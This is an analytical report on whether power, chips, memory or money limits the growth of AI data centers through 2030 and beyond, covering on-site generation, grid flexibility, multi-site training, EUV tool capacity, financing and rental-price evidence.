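xAI got around the delay by putting Colossus 2's power plant just across the state border, in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year as temporary equipment, without an air permit. In March 2026 it approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. The move changed the regulator, but people in the area still breathe the exhaust. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court, and if they win, other developers could lose one of the quickest ways to start.

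In New Mexico, Project Jupiter's developer tried to stay below the limit by dividing its turbines into two plants and proposing to cap one at 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The state thought it couldn't enforce a cap so close to the limit, and the public sent in 7,155 comments. The developer withdrew the plan in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 92% less. But the state's supreme court paused the new permit in August and refused in September to lift the pause.

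Texas approves power plants much faster. It approved a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks, for a fee of $900. This speed is one reason developers plan so many off-grid sites there. The governor's freeze on new projects could therefore slow on-site power as well as grid connections.

On-site plants also need a steady supply of gas. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the AI buildout but could slow it. The United States is less vulnerable than most countries because it produces its own gas. High oil prices can also increase its gas supply, since companies then drill more oil wells, many of which also produce gas.

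Getting the gas to the site is harder. A 13-mile pipeline for the power plants that will serve Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will take 19 months from application to first use. Holbrook and colleagues expect Project Jupiter's pipeline, which is already late, to be delayed again until April or May 2027, and they expect full supply only in mid-2028. They also found that the Nexus Hubbard campus had applied for a permit for 5.2 GW of generators while its gas contract covered about 750 MW.

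### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels need no fuel and no air permit, and the United States can make or import more of them than it installs. But they produce nothing at night and little in bad weather. Epoch AI estimates that supporting 1 GW of data centers takes about 5 GW of panels. The country installed 40 GW of solar in 2024. The panels installed in five more years at that rate would support about 40 GW of data centers, if nobody else used the power.

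Land is a fairly small obstacle to powering data centers with solar panels. Five gigawatts of panels would cover about 150 square kilometers, or two and a half Manhattans. Panels for 100 GW of data centers would take up about 1% of the country's sunniest land.

Batteries are a bigger problem. The United States added roughly 20 GW of them between 2024 and 2025, so it could add about 100 GW in five years. If each could run for four hours at full power, they would store 400 gigawatt-hours, enough to power only about 27 GW of data centers through 15 hours without sun. Epoch AI suggests importing more batteries and reusing those from electric cars.

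Crusoe and the recycling company Redwood Materials run a data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and old car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. They plan to expand it to 20 MW, but a 1 GW site would be 50 times that size. It would also need extra safety equipment, because circuit breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes, and batteries and solar panels produce a much smaller surge than engines do.

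For now, batteries are more useful to AI data centers in gas plants, where they smooth out swings in demand and cover breakdowns, than as storage for solar power. A data center that runs mainly on solar is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated one close to the size AI companies want.

### Using less when the grid is busiest

Utilities build enough power plants for the few hours of highest demand, so many are idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) found that demand averaged only 53% of its peak across 22 regions that account for 95% of peak demand in the continental United States.

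They estimated how many new users could share this unused capacity if those users cut back at the busiest times:

1. They took each region's hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and added the same amount of new demand to every hour.
2. Whenever the total exceeded the region's highest past peak for that season, the new users had to give up the excess.
3. They increased the new demand until its users were losing 0.25% of the electricity they could have used in an average year.

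The regions could take 76 GW of new demand in total with cuts of 0.25%, 98 GW with cuts of 0.5%, and 126 GW with cuts of 1%. At 0.25%, the cuts would be fairly mild, spread over about 85 hours a year and lasting 1.7 hours at a time on average. In nearly 90% of those hours, the new users would keep at least half their power.

These power cuts would be brief, even for companies that don't like to idle expensive chips. Losing 0.25% of a year's electricity is like shutting down for 22 hours, or less than five days over five years. A company would therefore gain more computing time than it lost if agreeing to the cuts got it connected even a week earlier. It could also keep serving customers during the cuts by pausing training, moving work to another region, or running batteries and backup generators.

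The 76 GW figure is less certain. Norris and colleagues left out the limits of transmission lines and how quickly power plants can change their output, and they warn that the result isn't an accurate estimate of how much demand the grid can take. The capacity is also spread across the country. Only 6.5 GW of it is in the main Texas grid, although developers plan almost 100 GW of data centers in the state. Any growth in demand since 2024 has used up some of this capacity.

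In some places, the cuts would also be deeper than the study assumes. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that PJM's July 2026 auction fell about 6.8 GW short of the capacity the grid needs for 2028–29. A shortage like that would force flexible users to cut back more often. Elsewhere, the study's estimate could be too low because it leaves out the reserves that utilities keep above past peaks.

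Flexible connections are spreading slowly. Google has agreed to cut its power use in Indiana and Tennessee when demand is high. Since July 2026, Texas rules have let data centers connect at full size if the grid operator can reduce their power use when lines are overloaded. In November, PJM asked FERC to approve similar services from March 2027, according to The Vanguard USA. Other grid operators proposed rules for flexible users that month (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

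But *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that utilities and data centers were still looking for common operating guidelines in June. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect contracts and regulation to hold it back in the near term. The obstacle is mostly institutional, because cutting power use would cost so little.

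### Training one model at many sites

Developers who can't get enough power in one place can train a single model at several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a plan for a 10 GW training run across 23 data centers in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber-optic cable.

Each site would have a full copy of the model. For every training step, the developer would divide a batch of data among the sites, and each site would calculate how its share should change the model. The sites would then combine their results and apply the same update to every copy. Processing a batch would take about five seconds, so the exchange between sites would have to take much less time.

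Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange between data centers would involve about 1.2 petabits of data. A link that carries 6 petabits a second would transfer this in about 0.19 seconds, and the signal's travel time would add 0.02 seconds. These exchanges would make training take at most 5% longer. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major Atlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

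The design relies on gas plants that rarely run and have 300–800 MW to spare. One in Maryland produces 2% of the electricity it could. Epoch AI doubts that these plants would be available, and air permits are one possible reason. Some gas plants avoid a full review because their operators agree to limit their running hours, and they would need that review to run all year. So the design supports the claim that distance isn't a serious obstacle more strongly than the claim that the power is ready to use.

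Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Newer training methods should be easier to divide between sites because they use much of their compute on having the model attempt practice problems, which each site can do separately.

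Using many sites adds links that can fail and requires the developer to get permits and workers in many places. A future training method might also need faster communication than distant sites can manage. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest campuses they can, and to spread out mainly when they want more than about 10 GW. Companies that spread out would still need their own cables. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that groups training over the public internet are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

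This makes the power supply at any one site a weak limit on the size of training runs, though it doesn't reduce the total power AI needs.

### Building abroad or in orbit

If getting power in the United States takes too long, companies can build elsewhere. Dylan Patel says data centers are going up much faster in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, but he estimates that over 70% of AI data centers are still in the United States. The Persian Gulf has plenty of energy and money, but it has looked riskier since the war in Iran, which Epoch AI warned could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Foreign sites also raise the security concerns that led Anthropic to argue for building in the United States. Building abroad could relieve an American shortage fairly quickly, but only if governments allow the chips and models to leave the country.

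Musk wants to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and they wouldn't need a grid connection. But electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Free electricity would save about 10 cents an hour per H100, or $4,400 over five years. There would also be savings on land and buildings, but for orbit to be cheaper overall, launching the chip with its solar panels and radiators would have to cost less than the total saved.

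Repairs would be another problem for data centers in orbit. Dylan Patel says about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation. Sometimes a technician only has to plug the chip back in, but even that would be hard there. Patel doesn't expect data centers in space this decade, and thinks permits in Texas or Wyoming are much easier to get than a working site in orbit. Orbit would make more sense if companies ran out of places to build on Earth, but they are far from that point.

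### Enough for 10, 100 or 500 GW?

AI companies could get ten gigawatts without waiting for the grid. The on-site generators already on order could supply several times that much, even if many projects fail. A developer who wanted all ten gigawatts for one training run could spread the run across several sites.

Reaching 100 GW of AI data centers in the United States by 2030 looks possible but tight. The country had roughly 15 GW at the end of 2025, so it would need another 85 GW. If all 75 GW of generators on order went to American sites, they could support about 65 GW of data centers, including cooling, after allowing for spares. If a third of those generators never ran, the rest would support a little over 40 GW, and the grid would have to supply the remaining 40 GW or so.

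Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid to gain about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. At that rate, AI would need about half of the grid's new capacity through 2030, or less if data centers agreed to use less power when demand is high. If the country had 80 GW for AI instead of the 100 GW needed, it would be about seven months behind the trend. This supports Epoch AI's view that power will cause delays of months, at least until 2030.

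These routes wouldn't be enough for 500 GW by 2035. Going from 100 GW to 500 GW in five years would mean adding 80 GW a year, more than the 60 GW of turbines the three largest makers might produce annually for the whole world. Judging by Nexus Hubbard's contract, each gigawatt of engines burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so 500 GW at full power would burn about 100 billion cubic feet a day, close to current US production. Running the extra 400 GW on solar would take 2,000 GW of panels, or 50 years of installations at the 2024 rate. Flexible connections can use the grid's spare capacity only once, and even cuts of 5% would free only 215 GW.

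Companies could still reach that scale with many more factories, pipelines, transmission lines and power plants, but these take years to build. Construction would have to start around 2030 or earlier, before companies knew whether AI would earn enough to pay for it. At that scale, paying double for power would help only if companies committed the money years in advance.

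## Will chips, memory or money run short before power does?

Chips and memory will probably be at least as scarce as power until about 2028, and after that money may become the tightest limit. Companies short of power can use several kinds of generator, but new chip factories take two to three years to build, and the most advanced ones all depend on machines from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. Dylan Patel therefore expects the main bottleneck to move from power back to chips, and then to the supply of ASML's machines by 2028 or 2029.

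### From wafer to AI chip

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory, or fab, builds billions of transistors. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it builds them up in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine light on it through a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines then remove or add material to follow the pattern. A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process goes through about 70 rounds of this. (The "3-nanometer" label refers to a generation of technology, and few features on the chip are actually that size.)

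About 20 of the 70 layers are so fine that they need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's tools make this light by hitting tiny droplets of tin with a laser, then use mirrors to direct it onto the wafer. Each tool costs $300–400 million. ASML builds it, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and puts it back together, which takes many months.

A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM, the standard kind of memory chip, placed beside the processor. One stack of the latest type moves about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory along the same length of the processor's edge would move at most 0.13 terabytes a second, so the processor would be idle most of the time. But a wafer of HBM stores only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

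Packaging, the last step, joins the processors and memory on a shared base. A few years ago, a shortage of capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, limited the supply of AI chips. The industry expanded capacity fairly quickly because packaging is much simpler than making the chips.

### Memory and factory space

Patel thinks the tightest limit in 2026 and 2027 is space in chip factories, especially for memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. They started again only after prices had risen sharply, and a factory takes about two years to build, so few new ones will open before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, memory makers have no room for more machines, even if they can get them.

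AI is taking memory from phones and computers. Consumer devices still used more than half of the world's memory in March 2026. Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, because memory was becoming too expensive for cheap models. But cheap phones contain little memory, and one bit of HBM takes up as much wafer area as three or four bits of ordinary DRAM. So even a steep fall in phone sales would free only a modest amount of memory for AI.

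AI has less processor-factory capacity left to take from other users. Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, at 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones at 21%. Switching all the smartphone business to high-performance computing would give that category a one-time increase of about 30%.

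Buyers can get few extra chips at short notice. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more capacity after demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, and TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

TSMC is expanding quickly. In January 2026 it planned to spend up to $56 billion that year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* By October the plan was $60–64 billion, and 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that analysts on average expected $75 billion for 2027. TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

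Some of this capacity will arrive soon. TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometer chip output in 2027 and to start production at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). But the extra 3-nanometer fab it announced in October won't start production until the first half of 2028.

Chip supply is still growing fast, though customers want more. In Anews' *Nvidia expects to double chip sales next year, CEO says* (2026), Jensen Huang forecasts that Nvidia will sell twice as many chips in 2027 as in 2026. Nvidia doesn't disclose how many chips it sells, and the forecast covers more than AI processors, but Huang could hardly make it without promises of supply from TSMC and the memory makers.

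### How many gigawatts of chips can EUV tools make?

Once enough fabs are open, Patel expects the supply of EUV tools to set the limit. He calculates it for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips:

1. One gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from the 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of memory.
2. The 3-nanometer wafers each pass through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers need fewer passes each and bring the total to about 2 million.
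3. A tool that processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year.
4. One gigawatt of chips therefore keeps about 3.5 tools busy for a year.
5. Chipmakers already have 250–300 tools. Patel expected ASML to make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
6. If all 700 made AI chips, they could produce about 200 GW of them a year.

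These figures refer to IT power, so the data centers would need 20–30% more electricity than that for cooling and losses.

Patel estimated that the industry was adding 20–30 GW of AI chips a year in early 2026. At 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt, that would occupy 70–105 tools, well under half of those in use. This fits his view that factory space and memory are the bottlenecks today and EUV tools will be later.

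But his calculation also suggests that AI could keep growing on its current trend without running out of EUV tools. Ostrovsky's forecast implies that worldwide AI capacity will grow from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 200 GW in 2030, with about 60 GW added in 2030, including cooling. Adding that much would take only about a quarter of the 700 tools, plus more to replace old chips.

EUV tools would run short only if AI companies wanted several times more than this, and some say they do. Sam Altman wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much, and Musk wants to launch 100 GW a year into space. Together, these add up to more than 200 GW a year, though it is unclear whether anyone can pay for that much.

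### Testing the estimate

ASML has raised its plans since Patel made his estimate. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 EUV tools for 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 110 tools in 2028, passing Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. By October, ASML thought even this wouldn't satisfy its customers and was looking for ways to make more, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

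The speed of the tools matters more. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure, and a model due in early 2027 at 260. Patel's lower figure is partly justified, because many of the tools in use are older and slower, and fabs often expose fine patterns for longer than the official rating assumes. But Patel also said that he was ignoring improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. ASML sells upgrades for installed tools, which add capacity without new factory space.

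The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Tools in 2030 | AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 GW |
| ASML makes 110 tools a year from 2028 | 755 | 216 GW |
| ASML's output keeps growing 30% a year | 864 | 247 GW |
| Tools average 115 wafers an hour | 700 | 307 GW |
| AI gets half of the tools | 700 | 100 GW |

Even a much larger increase in ASML's output makes only a modest difference by 2030, because chipmakers already own, or ASML already planned to make, most of the tools that will be in use by then. Speed and AI's share could each change the 200 GW figure by half or more, so it is only a rough guide, but most reasonable changes to the assumptions leave the limit well above the current trend.

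Counting chips in gigawatts also hides a tradeoff between chips and power. Patel says that running a chip at twice the power might get about 20% more work out of it, given better cooling. A company with plenty of electricity and too few chips would find that worthwhile, while one short of power would run its chips at lower power. A chip shortage could therefore increase demand for power.

Making AI chips on older equipment would have a similar effect. On the podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested using 7-nanometer factories, which can make chips without EUV tools. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as one of the company's recent Blackwell chips, and some of that gap comes from Blackwell's better design. Dylan Patel replied that the gap in real use is much larger. When running two Chinese models at high speed, Blackwell does about 20 times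 as much work as Hopper, the generation before it.

This example partly supports the other side, though. Hopper and Blackwell use the same manufacturing process, so the twentyfold gain must come from design, including faster links between chips. Engineers could add some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometer chip, as Patel accepts, but others need more transistors than an older process can fit. The 7-nanometer chips would also use more power for the same work, so making them would help only if power were easier to get than advanced chips.

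A new kind of memory could also reduce demand for EUV tools. Memory makers plan to stack DRAM cells in vertical layers, as they already do in the storage chips in phones, and each EUV pass would then produce many more bits. Patel expects this at the end of the decade or soon after. He thinks a simple replacement for EUV itself is very unlikely by 2030.

### Why suppliers hesitate to expand

AI companies could easily afford more EUV tools. The 3.5 tools needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center that uses the chips costs about $50 billion. ASML and its suppliers have kept their expansion modest mainly because they have more to lose from a collapse in demand than their customers do.

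A fab or a turbine factory must earn back its cost over decades. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that, at normal profit margins, factories for data center parts are worth building only if AI demand lasts 10–30 years. The owner of an AI chip needs that demand to last only about five. Turbine makers remember the collapse of their market in the early 2000s, and memory makers remember the slump of 2023. John Neuffer, who heads the American chip industry's trade association, says executives keep telling him that nobody knows what will happen to AI construction in a year, "but my orders are completely full" (Jacobs 2026, *Global chip sales are on track to hit $1 trillion*).

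This caution adds up along the supply chain. Patel says that Nvidia plans for a little less compute than AI labs need, and Nvidia's suppliers plan for less again, sometimes only half. Each company also waits for clear signs of demand before it expands. His firm had argued since 2024 that models which reason at length would need far more memory. Memory prices took about a year to reflect this, memory makers took another three to six months to start building fabs, and the fabs will take two years to build. The total delay is more than three years, including more than a year before construction started.

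Customers can shorten the wait by taking on the risk themselves. Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders before Google and Amazon did, and Patel expects it to get over 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2027. He suggests an investor could pay ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV tools in two years, then resell that right. Speculators have done much the same with turbines, but he doubts ASML would agree.

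Suppliers have become less hesitant to expand during 2026. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says chipmakers are building faster because their customers have signed long-term commitments. In July, ASML told investors that it could carry out its planned expansion in its existing buildings, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It also expected sales to memory makers to grow 75% during the year. So higher demand eventually produces more supply, as Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author argued about turbines.

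Turbine buyers have alternatives, such as piston engines and fuel cells, but only ASML sells EUV tools. Each tool needs mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than 1,000 people do this specialized work. ASML can't double its output until Zeiss and thousands of other suppliers also expand.

Musk's planned Terafab shows how hard it would be for a newcomer to catch up. He wants to build a fab that processes a million wafers a month, more than any existing one. Patel thinks Musk could build the shell in a year or two but couldn't quickly develop a chipmaking process. TSMC said in October that it was discussing using Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC ran the factory. That would combine Musk's building with TSMC's expertise, but the factory would still need ASML's tools.

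### Chip sales and the labs' share of them

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of sixfold a year in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since, but this slowdown doesn't show that supplies are getting tighter. The 2023 figure reflects a surge of orders after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, most of them for the new H100. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, as Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026.

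Growth in raw computing power also understates how much more useful the chips have become. AI agents work with very long texts, so their speed depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate relies on a model of chip performance, and in a test, one of Nvidia's latest chips ran a real AI model at only about half the predicted speed. Epoch AI expects the gains to get smaller. Nvidia's move from the H200 to the GB300 raised each chip's capacity to run agents eightfold, but the move to Rubin should raise it only 2.2-fold.

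The leading labs have grown faster than total chip sales by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. Google and Meta owned about a third, but their AI labs probably used only around half of that. The rest ran other work, such as choosing which ads and posts people see, or served Google's cloud customers.

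Labs increase their share of chips by outbidding other users. When a smaller company's rental contract ends, a lab can offer more for the same chips. Anthropic has agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the first Colossus data center and part of the second. As long as labs can outbid other users, a chip shortage will hurt smaller companies first, and the largest training runs can keep growing.

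The best-resourced labs can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total for very long. Suppose the top five together had 45% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and their compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, while the world's triples. They would have about 90% by the middle of 2028. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's, so a limit on chip production would directly limit frontier AI.

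A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, so keeping up fourfold annual growth from then on would require spending to roughly triple every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

### Money as a limit

Companies will soon be unable to pay for AI data centers out of their own income. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, as a group, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending.

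AI labs have less cash but can still get chips. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its compute, so other companies pay for the chips up front. In one arrangement, investors set up a separate company that borrows money to buy chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays the loan from the lease payments. Forkast reports that Anthropic raised $71 billion this way in two months, with backing from the chip company Broadcom. The lenders can point to Anthropic's annualized revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May.

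Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's example that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop frontier compute from growing in the near term. But Anthropic is a favorable case, since few companies have ever grown so quickly.

The Information concludes the opposite, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck in AI construction. It said this when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which buy chips and rent them out. Both conclusions can be true, because lenders may compete to finance Anthropic while turning away less established companies. Those refusals would also affect the labs, which rent from such companies. For example, Anthropic's planned data center in West Virginia depends on whether Nscale can raise the money.

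The loans are risky because chips lose their value quickly. A data center that costs $50 billion per gigawatt rents for $10–13 billion a year, so it takes four to five years to earn back its cost, before paying for electricity and staff. Owners expect the chips to last about that long. If rents fell sharply after two years, many owners couldn't repay their loans, and lenders would probably stop financing new data centers. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes the analyst Zavier Wong, who expects chipmakers to be affected quickly if their biggest customers slow down.

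On these figures, money would run out long before EUV tools did. At $50 billion per gigawatt, adding 200 GW of chips a year would cost $10 trillion, ten times what companies are spending in 2026 and almost a tenth of the world's economic output. At Colossus 2's lower cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the total would still be $7.6 trillion.

Following the current trend would cost much less. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that $2 trillion would pay for about 66 GW in 2030, roughly what the trend requires that year. Spending would have to grow by only about 20% a year from its 2026 level, whereas the largest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. But AI would have to earn far more than it does now. At today's rents, 200 GW of data centers would cost their users roughly $2 trillion a year, more than 40 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in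 May. If AI earns that much by 2030, investors will probably keep paying for expansion, and the limits will be chips and power. If it earns far less, companies will cut their orders, leaving a surplus of both.

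## What do idle chips, prices and China's experience show about which limit binds now?

In late 2026 the supply of chips, especially their memory, probably limited AI compute worldwide more than power did, though power was the tighter limit at some American sites. Rents for AI chips rose through most of the year and companies kept old chips running, which would make little sense if the industry had far more chips than it could power. Yet Amazon was storing servers worth billions of dollars until it had the electricity to run them. China, which has plenty of power but few advanced chips, has much less AI compute than the United States.

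### What each view predicts

| | If power binds | If chips bind |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Wait in warehouses | Start work soon after they arrive |
| Prices of chips and memory | Soften as stocks build up | Rise |
| Old chips | Make way for new ones that do more work per watt | Keep running and hold their value |
| Buildings with power | Fetch a premium | Sometimes wait for servers |

A customer who rents an H100 gets a chip that already has a building and electricity, so the rent rises when working compute is scarce, whether the shortage is in chips, buildings or electricity. Rents can also fall because demand is weak. The price of memory is more informative about which limit binds, because companies buy memory before they need any power for it. What happens to old chips is also more informative than rents.

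### Chips waiting for power

The best-known evidence for a power shortage comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, an episode of the BG2 podcast from the end of October 2025, the host asked whether there might soon be too much compute. Nadella replied that Microsoft's biggest problem was getting power and finishing buildings near it fast enough. He said he had enough chips but not enough "warm shells" to plug them into. Tom's Hardware explains that a shell is an empty data center with power and other essentials in place.

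Nadella was describing a shortage of both finished buildings and electricity, and only at his own company. He spoke when H100 rental prices were near their lowest, which fits the prediction that chip prices fall when power is the binding constraint, but the market was very different five months later.

More recently, Business Insider reported in October 2026 on internal emails showing that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, expected $5 billion of Nvidia servers in August and another $3 billion a month after that. AWS was accepting the servers before its data centers were ready. According to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), some sites had floor space for more servers but no power for them, and at least one team had no clear plan for moving its servers out of storage.

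The emails give the value of deliveries but not how long the servers go unused. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* notes that the emails don't show that all of this equipment is idle. Amazon says that keeping finished hardware near where it will be installed is good practice. If chips and servers cost $30–35 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion of them would need about 150 MW, or about 15% of the IT power at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

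Amazon has had this problem for years. Fortune (2024) described an internal document that listed power first among the obstacles to Amazon's growth in the Americas, and reported that some of its data centers already lacked the electricity to operate fully. Amazon has probably lost sales because of the power shortage, but AWS's revenue was still 37% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

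### Musk's prediction

Elon Musk predicted at Davos on January 22, 2026, that "very soon, maybe even later this year", the industry would produce more chips than it could turn on, except in China (World Economic Forum transcript; Fortune 2026 confirms the date). He repeated the prediction on *Cheeky Pint* in February.

If Musk meant only that some companies would have chips they couldn't power, that was already true of Microsoft in 2025. A more useful test is whether the whole industry has a growing surplus of unpowered chips. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, thinks it does. In September he estimated that $200–300 billion of chips were in storage or without power. Earlier, in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* (Where's Your Ed At), he estimated that the data centers opened in 2025 had only about 3 GW of IT power in total, too little for all the chips sold.

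That 3 GW figure looks too low. OpenAI's capacity alone grew by 1.3 GW in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year. Zitron's $200–300 billion is also only about four to five months of chip purchases, if chips account for 60–70% of the nearly $1 trillion that companies are spending in 2026. Some chips are always in transit or being installed, and fitting out a finished building can take five months.

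Others in the industry share Musk's view of power. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports that Nvidia and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, said in October that grid connections were a bigger bottleneck than chips. Both companies sell products that get more work out of limited electricity. Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be 32 GW short of power through 2028, but a forecast can't show whether Musk was right about 2026.

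The supply of chips did grow as quickly as Musk expected. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to compute, those three months of shipments would need about 1.7 GW of IT power. If companies could not power so many chips, demand should have weakened and prices should have fallen, but prices rose.

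### What chips cost to rent

H100 rents have fallen and risen again since 2024. Willison (2024), in *11th October 2024*, quotes Eugene Cheah, founder of an AI hosting company, who wrote that rents had dropped from $8 an hour to $2 and advised readers not to buy H100s. Cheah attributed the drop to customers reselling reserved compute, wider use of free models and fewer new companies training their own, none of which is related to power.

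The table combines several measures, so small differences between rows mean little. The index figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025), the contract prices from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the October 2026 prices from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
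|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
| October 2024 | $2.00 | Cheah's figure |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised prices |

Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did the same work more cheaply. But AI agents, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code, created so much demand that by March 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis earns money by helping AI labs find chips to rent, so it knows this market well but also benefits from interest in it.

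The rise continued into the autumn. IntuitionLabs, which tracks cloud companies' published prices, found that Runpod raised its H100 price from $3.29 an hour to $3.99 between August and October. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the last week of November, rents for the B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, fell while those for three older models rose. A single week's fall is too little to show that there is a surplus.

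### Memory prices and old chips

Memory prices rose sixfold in the year to spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some data center operators slowed or abandoned plans to install AI servers. These operators had the opposite problem from Nadella's, since they lacked affordable servers.

Rents for different chips also suggest that memory is scarce. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H200 rents rose 160% between January and October 2026, while H100 rents rose only 35%. The two chips have the same processor and maximum power, and differ mainly in memory, with 141 gigabytes on the H200 and 80 on the H100. A power shortage should affect both about equally, so the H200's much larger rise suggests that customers were paying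 for memory.

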